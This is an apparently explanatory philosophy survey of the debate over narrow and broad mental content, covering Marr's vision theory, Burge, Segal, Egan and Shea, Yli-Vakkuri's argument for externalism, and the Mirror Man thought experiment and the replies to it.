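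An early step is to find places in the image where the brightness changes suddenly. Suppose the brightness along a row of points is 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50. The differences between neighbouring points are 0, 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, 0, and the differences between those numbers are 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0. This last list changes from positive to negative in the middle, where the brightness is rising fastest. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing. (His formula works in two dimensions and smooths the image first.) The calculation is the same whether the change comes from the edge of a table, a stripe of paint or the end of a shadow.

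From the zero-crossings, the visual system builds what Marr called the primal sketch, a description of the edges, bars and blobs in the image. It then works out how far away the visible surfaces are and how they slant. Finally, it forms a three-dimensional representation that we can use to recognise objects.

Many different arrangements of objects could produce the same flat image, so the image alone never determines what is out there. The visual system usually gets the right answer because the way it works suits regularities in our environment. Morton, in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*, explains that Marr called these regularities "natural constraints". One is that most things are rigid. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid object are enough to determine the points' three-dimensional arrangement, provided they do not all lie in one plane.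 A visual system that treats moving points as parts of a rigid object will therefore do well on Earth, but it would do badly in a world where most things were as soft as jellyfish.

### Cracks and shadows

Suppose that thin shadows often fall on the walls where Anna lives and normally cause a certain state, V, in her visual system. Occasionally a crack of the same width causes V instead. Anna's duplicate lives where the light behaves differently and there are no such shadows, so cracks normally cause V in her.

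According to Burge's 1986 reading of Marr, Anna's V represents a shadow and her duplicate's represents a crack. When both look at a crack, only Anna misperceives it. Burge thinks Marr identifies what a visual state represents partly by what normally causes it, so the same internal state could have represented something else in a different environment.

Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 that in both women V represents a thin dark mark that could be either a crack or a shadow. He called such a mark a "crackdow". If he is right, Anna does not misperceive the crack. Segal argued that what a visual state represents depends closely on how the next stage of processing uses it, and nothing in either woman's visual system distinguishes cracks from shadows.

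Burge might answer that later stages could use V in a way that suits only shadows. For example, Anna's brain might treat a wall as unbroken whenever V occurs, which would be a good reason to say that V represents a shadow. But her duplicate's brain would treat walls in the same way, so we would have an equally good reason to say that V represents a shadow in the duplicate, even though there are no such shadows where the duplicate lives.

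Egan thinks Burge and Segal are both wrong to treat content as part of Marr's theory. In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, she imagines moving a person to surroundings where her visual states would, on Burge's account, have different contents. The person's visual system would still compute the same functions in the same way, so Egan finds it implausible that we would need a different theory of her vision. Against Segal, she objects that a content duplicates share in all possible surroundings would have to cover everything that could normally cause the state in any of those surroundings. Besides cracks and shadows, V would have to represent hairs, pencil lines and things that do not exist on Earth. It is hard to see how such a content could explain anything that a description of the image does not.

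For Egan, content is a gloss that helps us understand the computations. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992), she compares content with James Clerk Maxwell's picture of lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes. The picture made the mathematics easier to follow, but electromagnetic theory is not about liquid.

Marr's writings do not clearly support any of the three. In 1992 Egan saw no evidence that Marr was interested in contents that concern only the image. By 1999 she thought that he did give zero-crossings such a content, which is narrow, but only as a last resort, because they don't correlate with anything simple in the world. She reported that Marr took the structures he called edges to represent a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. This is rather like representing a crackdow, but the list includes only what correlates with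 edges in our environment, so Egan counts the content as broad.

Marr's view of explanation also favours Burge. Marr thought that a theory of what the visual system computes should also explain why that computation is appropriate, and we cannot explain this without describing the world. Egan can reply that facts about the world are extra assumptions used with the theory. But then the dispute is partly about what counts as part of the theory, which probably doesn't matter much. Burge has since become more confident. In an interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he describes externalism about perception as a framework that psychologists of perception had assumed without stating it.

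Even if Burge is right about psychologists, the content of V may still cause nothing, since V leads to the same next step in Anna as in her duplicate. Egan's *How to Think About Mental Content* distinguishes a representation's content from its vehicle, the physical state that has causal powers and produces behaviour. Burge would deny that only the vehicle's physical properties matter causally, but Marr's theory gives him no new reason to deny it.

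### Getting home

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) describes what broad content explains if the steps inside the head depend only on the intrinsic properties of vehicles. He is concerned with the states that cognitive scientists find in brains, not with ordinary beliefs and desires. Animals tend to produce certain results, such as finding food, partly because natural selection, learning or their own survival has preserved the behaviour that leads to them. According to Shea, an internal state represents something outside the animal when a relation between the two, such as a reliable correlation, helps explain how the animal achieves such a result. We can then explain successful behaviour by correct representation and unsuccessful behaviour by misrepresentation.

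A desert ant wanders about in search of food and then heads straight back to its nest, because its brain has kept track of the nest's distance and direction. If somebody picks up the ant just before it sets off for home and puts it down twenty metres to the east, it walks about as far as it would have, in the same direction, and ends up about twenty metres east of the nest. The ant's internal state and leg movements may be just as they would have been if nobody had moved it. But it does not get home, and we can explain why by saying that its brain misrepresents where the nest is.

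Somebody who knew the ant's exact movements and the position of the nest could predict, without mentioning representation, that it would miss the nest. But that prediction would not explain why ants that take such different routes nearly always get home when nobody moves them. Content is useful here because it lets us describe what all these journeys have in common.

In *Content Is Pragmatic*, a 2020 commentary on the book, Egan argued that Shea can assign definite contents only by relying on what we find it useful to explain. The ant's state correlates with the direction of its nest, but also with the direction of its starting point. These are normally the same place, so either correlation would explain how the ant gets home. Shea could reply that ants have survived because they returned to their nests, not to their starting points. This reply is sensible for ants, but it helps externalists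 about water less, since XYZ would have kept Oscar's ancestors alive just as well.

Shea's account also supports a more modest claim than Burge's. Whether the ant gets home depends on how its internal state is related to the world, so an explanation of its success naturally has to mention the world. But moving the ant made its internal state incorrect without changing any of the steps it took.

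## Whether duplicates can share contents that are true or false

Moving the desert ant turned a correct internal state into an incorrect one without changing anything inside the ant. Similarly, a person's belief can be true while the matching belief of an internal duplicate is false. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts, Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250". Varnsen is in room 250 and his duplicate is in room 251, so Varnsen's belief is true and his duplicate's is false. If the two beliefs have the same content, that content seems to be both true and false.

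Strict internalists and supporters of the two-content view both say that duplicates share a content, so both have to explain whether that content can be true or false. They could say that it is neither, but then it is unclear why we should call it a content.

### Externalism without thought experiments

Yli-Vakkuri (2017), in *Semantic externalism without thought experiments*, turns the problem into a short argument.

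1. Two duplicates can have corresponding beliefs that differ in truth value.
2. A belief always has the same truth value as its content.
3. So corresponding beliefs of duplicates can differ in content.

In this argument, a person's beliefs correspond to a duplicate's beliefs in the way that Varnsen's heart corresponds to his duplicate's heart. Externalism follows from the premises even in a very weak logic, so an internalist has to reject one of them. Yli-Vakkuri thinks Putnam's thought experiment succeeded, but points out that opponents can always dispute the details of a story.

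The first premise concerns two duplicates in the same world, as Varnsen and his duplicate are. Comparing beliefs across worlds raises no problem for internalists, because a single content can be true in one possible world and false in another. Oscar's belief that some lakes are salty is true, for example, but he could have had the same belief in a world where every lake was fresh.

Yli-Vakkuri defends the second premise by arguing that exceptions are impossible. Jones cannot falsely believe that Antwerp is in Belgium if it is in Belgium, or truly believe that Antwerp is in the Netherlands if it is not.

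In *Broad properties of beliefs*, a reply in the journal *Analysis*, Rieppel (2018) argues that the most plausible reason to give an internalist for the first premise undermines the second. Other reasons probably depend on the thought experiments that Yli-Vakkuri wanted to avoid. In Varnsen's case, for example, an internalist will agree that the two men's beliefs differ in truth value. But she may say that both men believe something that is true relative to one of them and false relative to the other, so what they believe has no truth value of its own for their beliefs to match. Beliefs about water are harder to treat this way, but we need the Twin Earth thought experiment to show that duplicates' beliefs about water can differ in truth value.

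Sawyer is an externalist who would welcome a proof of externalism, but in *Is there a deductive argument for semantic externalism?* (2018) she argues that internalists can reject one premise for some beliefs and the other premise for the rest. Suppose two duplicates each think "that is an apple", one looking at an apple and the other at a pear. The content they share may be like a sentence with a blank, "... is an apple", which each man applies to the fruit in front of him. The first man's belief is true and the second's is false, but the shared content is neither, so the second premise fails. For beliefs without an indexical element, Sawyer cites Segal's view that Oscar and Twin Oscar share a concept that covers both liquids. If both men guess that water always contains oxygen, both are wrong, because their concept also covers XYZ, which contains none. On this view duplicates never differ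 in the truth value of such beliefs, so the first premise fails.

This is consistent but has an odd result. If Oscar guessed in 1750 that water always contains oxygen, most of us would say he was right. Segal has to say he was wrong, because of a liquid on a planet Oscar had never heard of. An internalist who wants to avoid this result can say that beliefs about water have an indexical element too, as Newman does.

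### Truth relative to a person and a time

David Lewis noticed in 1979 that internalists must let the same content be true for one person or time and false for another. They can do this by evaluating a content at an index, which is a list of the things its truth is relative to. If the list consists of a possible world, a person and a time, Varnsen and his duplicate believe the same thing, which is true relative to Varnsen and false relative to his duplicate. Newman's indexical propositions work in much this way, and we can understand diagonal propositions and Chalmers's sets of scenarios similarly.

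Yli-Vakkuri thinks this gives internalists no good way to resist the short argument. If they reject the second premise, they are committed to cases like Jones's. If they say it makes no sense to call a content simply true, they have to explain away the work of relativists such as John MacFarlane, who has shown how to define an ordinary word "true" within a relativist theory.

But the example of Antwerp favours Yli-Vakkuri, because whether Antwerp is in Belgium does not vary from one thinker to another. Suppose that it is raining in Manchester but not in Leeds, and that Oscar, in Manchester, believes the indexical proposition that it is raining. His cousin in Leeds would sound confused if she said, "Oscar believes that it's raining, and it isn't, but his belief is true," but sensible if she added "there" after "raining" and "here" after "isn't". We supply the place when we report such beliefs,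 so our reports can have contents that are simply true or false even if Oscar's thought does not.

This helps supporters of the two-content view more than strict internalists, who say that the content we ordinarily report is narrow. In *Précis of narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) argue for this point with an example that involves no natural kinds. Juhani is hungry and believes that Juhani is hungry, but his duplicate in a distant land does not believe that Juhani is hungry. A strict internalist could answer that the two men believe the same content, which represents to Juhani that Juhani is hungry and represents something else to his duplicate. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call this reconstruction "rather desperate". It does require the phrase after "believes that" to describe what the shared content represents to someone, rather than state the content itself.

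### Mirror Man

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argued in *Narrow Content* (2018) that even if truth is relative to an index of a world, a person and a time, narrow content can't always give a thought the truth value it actually has. They count content as narrow if it depends only on what a thought is like and how it is related to the rest of the thinker's inner life, described without mentioning particular individuals. Whenever the internalist adds something to the index, they look for two thoughts that match internally and have the same index but differ in truth value. Sawyer goes through this sequence in *The Nature of Content*, and the table gives its main steps.

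| What truth is relative to | Matching thoughts with different truth values |
|---|---|
| World | Oscar and Twin Oscar, in the same world, each think "water contains hydrogen" |
| World and person | Loop Lady's inner life repeats exactly every hundred years, and she switches between Earth and Twin Earth each time |
| World, person and time | Mirror Man thinks two matching thoughts at once |
| World, person, time and location | Mirror Angel is like Mirror Man but has no location |

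(There is also a Loop Lady who travels in time, which leads to a separate entry in the index for the time as she experiences it.)

Mirror Man is the most important of these characters. The left half of his body, including his brain, is a perfect mirror image of the right half. The philosopher Kit Fine stands on his left, and a wax model that looks exactly like Fine stands on his right. Mirror Man uses the left half of his brain to think "Kit is human" about the man, and the right half to think "Kit is human" about the model. The first thought is true and the second is false. The two thoughts match internally, so any narrow content they have must be the same. They also belong to the same person in the same world at the same time, so making truth relative to a person, world or time cannot explain why they differ in truth value.

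An internalist can end the sequence by making truth relative to the thought itself. Mirror Man's two thoughts can then share a content that is true relative to one and false relative to the other. But this makes shared contents too easy to find. As Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne point out, we could give every thought the same content and attribute all differences in truth value to differences in the index. Oscar's belief that his glass is full would then have the same content as his belief that it is empty, though only the first would lead him to drink from it. An internalist who wants content to explain behaviour therefore needs contents that do more than yield the right truth values.

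Mirror Man's reasoning is another difficulty. Suppose he thinks "Kit is human" and "Kit is tall", both with the left half of his brain, and correctly infers that something is both human and tall. It would be a mistake to draw the same conclusion from the left half's "Kit is human" and the right half's "Kit is tall", because those thoughts are about different things. But the narrow contents are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why only the first inference is good.

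Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suggest that an internalist would do better to appeal to relations between thoughts. They imagine four identical spheres at the corners of a square, with A connected to B, and C to D. Each sphere is connected to exactly one other, so we cannot work out which pairs are connected from descriptions of the individual spheres. Similarly, two thoughts on the same side of Mirror Man's brain may be connected in a way that two thoughts on opposite sides are not. This connection is internal and could affect what he does next, but it is not part of the content of either thought.

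### Left, right and two thinkers

Chalmers denies that the halves of Mirror Man's brain are exactly alike, because one is the mirror image of the other. *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content* (Jerzak 2020) supports this kind of reply with a chemical example. Some molecules come in two mirror-image forms that taste different to us. Suppose an orange and a lemon differed only in this way. A baker who asked for a lemon and got an orange could reasonably complain, even if the two fruits counted as exactly alike in their intrinsic qualities. Being a lemon would then depend on more than those qualities, but not on the fruit's surroundings in the way Putnam thought the meaning of "water" did.

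Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that a left glove and a right glove can be intrinsic duplicates. They also do not accept that left and right feel different in a way that distinguishes the two thoughts. Even if they are wrong about gloves, one could imagine a creature whose halves match by rotation, like the two halves of the letter S. Neither half would be the mirror image of the other, so Chalmers would need a different reply.

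Rotation would not be a problem for the view in *In Defence of Narrow Content* (Hattiangadi 2019). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hattiangadi suggests that Mirror Man's hemispheres are in effect two thinkers. Each then has one thought about Kit, and truth relative to a person is enough. Jerzak likewise asks what makes Mirror Man one person rather than a pair of conjoined twins, and whether his halves work together.

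Both replies leave internalists with a content that could explain behaviour. A thought on the left may move the body differently from a matching thought on the right, and if there are two thinkers, we can explain each one's behaviour as we would explain Varnsen's. But according to the encyclopedia, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that raise the same problem without allowing either reply. In *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021), Jackson and Stoljar go further than Chalmers and Hattiangadi, distinguishing five interpretations of Mirror Man and arguing that the example does not refute internalism on any of them.

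### Contents of a whole thinker

Jerzak's main complaint is that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne pay too little attention to behaviour. Many people are drawn to internalism because Oscar and Twin Oscar would act alike. Philosophers who tie content to behaviour in this way may not accept that a belief is a separate item in one part of the brain. Stalnaker, for example, doubts that we can pick out a belief without mentioning its content and then ask what content it would have had on Twin Earth. We can say that a dog whining at the treat cupboard expects a treat without supposing that any particular part of its brain is that expectation.

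If only whole thinkers have contents, we don't have to attribute to Mirror Man two thoughts with the same content and different truth values. We might say only that he falsely believes there is a human being on each side of him.

Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also thinks that believing something is a state of a person, not an event in part of their brain. We can say that Juhani buttered the toast in the kitchen, but it is odd to say that in his office Juhani believed that snow is white. But Byrne thinks this makes things worse for internalists, because Mirror Man is still a counterexample to views on which truth is relative to a world, a person and a time, and internalists cannot make truth relative to individual thoughts if there are no such thoughts.

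Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne defend their focus on individual thoughts with a story about a baboon. Two duplicate brains each have one belief in a red half and another in a blue half. Whenever a baboon is near a brain, that brain's two beliefs swap contents. One brain is near a baboon and the other is not. The two thinkers believe the same things overall, so if we looked only at the whole thinkers, we might wrongly conclude that their content is narrow, even though the content of each belief depends on whether a baboon is nearby.

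Byrne replies that this content is not narrow, because content that duplicates share should explain their behaviour in the same way. Suppose that each thinker goes to the pub because of the sentence stored in the red half of the brain, while the sentence in the blue half has no effect. For one thinker, the red sentence means that the pub is open, but for the other, who is near the baboon, it means that snow is white. The belief that the pub is open therefore explains the first thinker's trip but not the duplicate's.

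Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded in a 2021 reply to Byrne that some of their objections to contents of whole thinkers were not decisive. They also described a way to construct such contents on which "Mirror Man would not pose a threat", though they thought other threats remained.

This option is promising for somebody who mainly wants to predict what people will do, but less so for somebody who wants to know whether Oscar's belief about the glass moved his arm in virtue of its content. Oscar also believes that Paris is in France, and we want to say that this belief had nothing to do with his reaching. If content belongs only to Oscar as a whole, it is hard to say which part of that content moved his arm. Byrne's own answer to the baboon story relies on being able to tell which of two stored sentences caused somebody to go to the pub.

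### Contents that depend on particular thoughts

Chalmers also replies that content could depend on which particular thoughts and experiences a person has, not only on what they are like. Mirror Man's two thoughts can then have different contents because they are different thoughts. Duplicates' thoughts can also have different contents, but Chalmers thinks the view is still "internalist enough to be interesting", since a person's own thoughts and experiences are internal.

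Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) defend a view of this kind in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* They suggest that Mirror Man thinks of each figure as the person causing *this* experience, with a different experience in each case. Searle used the same idea to answer Putnam.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object that internalism is too easy to satisfy, since we can invent any number of ways to pair thoughts with contents that depend only on what is inside the thinker. Bourget and Mendelovici answer that internalism is about the content a thought really has, which is what the thought represents, and not about invented pairings. They hold that it is a substantial claim to say this content depends only on what is inside the thinker. That seems right, though internalists still have to explain what makes a thought represent one thing and not another.

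Bourget and Mendelovici also question whether a thought must have only one truth value. If it has both a broad and a narrow content, one might be true and the other false. Supporters of the two-content view could then reject Yli-Vakkuri's second premise, but they would have to say that Oscar can be both right and wrong in thinking a single thought.

In *Galacticism, thought-relativism, quasi-internalism* (2020), Speaks considers how internalists might develop two views, one on which truth is relative to particular thoughts and one on which content depends on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Speaks argues that the first view must turn into the second to give the right results about what we can know without experience. Chalmers is more hopeful about the first view. We seem able to think "the thinker of this very thought is human", and whether that is true depends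 on which thought we are evaluating.

The two views differ in whether shared content can explain why duplicates behave alike. If truth is relative to thoughts, duplicates can still share a content that explains why they move alike, provided we have some way to exclude the useless contents that all thoughts share. If content depends on particular thoughts, duplicates have different contents, so shared content cannot explain why they move alike. Searle's answer to Putnam had the same drawback. Bourget and Mendelovici can accept this, because they do not think internalists must explain action by narrow content. But anyone who became an internalist to save mental causation would lose their reason for being one if they accepted the second view.

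### Being true of something

Sawyer thinks internalists should never have added to the index. In her example, Alfred points at a zebra called Zed and says "That is a zebra". He might instead have pointed at Dez, a disguised donkey that looked the same to him. In one sense his belief would then have been different, since it would have been about Dez rather than Zed, but he would have thought of the animal in the same way. Following Burge, Sawyer says that the two beliefs have the same content, which is true *of* Zed and false *of* Dez.

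Mirror Man's two thoughts can share a content in the same way. That content is true of Kit Fine and false of the wax model, and explaining why doesn't require a list of worlds, people, times and places. Sawyer treats the name "Kit" as indexical here, because otherwise the two thoughts could not both match internally and be about different things.

This reply works well for explaining behaviour. If Alfred is afraid of zebras, he will back away from Zed and from Dez in the same way, and the content he applies to both animals explains why. Sawyer mentions that several philosophers have thought explanations of action need such contents. But the shared content is not true or false until somebody applies it to something, which is close to what Fodor conceded about his own narrow contents. Sawyer's reply also does not show that the content is narrow. She and Burge are externalists, and they think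 Alfred's concept of a zebra depends on his surroundings even if the content he applies to Zed and Dez is the same.

### What happens to indexical propositions

Neither Yli-Vakkuri's short argument nor Varnsen's case refutes Newman, who denies that everything we believe is simply true or false.

Byrne gives a reason to be suspicious of indexical propositions. We say that a proposition is true in one possible world and false in another, but Byrne thinks that a world is itself a very detailed proposition. Something is then true in a world only in the sense that it follows from that proposition. If so, relativity to worlds gives us no reason to expect truth to be relative to people or times as well. Newman therefore needs independent grounds for indexical propositions, such as Perry's discovery that he was the shopper making a mess, although Byrne's argument does not show that such propositions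 are impossible.

Mirror Man is more of a problem. Newman allows truth to be relative to people, places and times, so he could say that the two thoughts occur in different places, a few centimetres apart. Mirror Angel, who has no location, would still be a problem, though a physicalist may doubt that such a thinker is possible. More seriously, "around here" normally means the thinker's neighbourhood, not one side of his head. A proposition whose truth varies between the two sides of somebody's head is very unlike anything we ordinarily take people to believe.

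Real people are not symmetrical, so Newman could keep ordinary indexical propositions for them and treat Mirror Man separately. But strict internalism covers all possible duplicates, so an exception for Mirror Man would need justification. Newman could instead follow Sawyer and say that Mirror Man's shared content is true of one figure and false of the other. That content would then be only part of a proposition, and it would no longer be what we report when we say that somebody believes that Kit is human.
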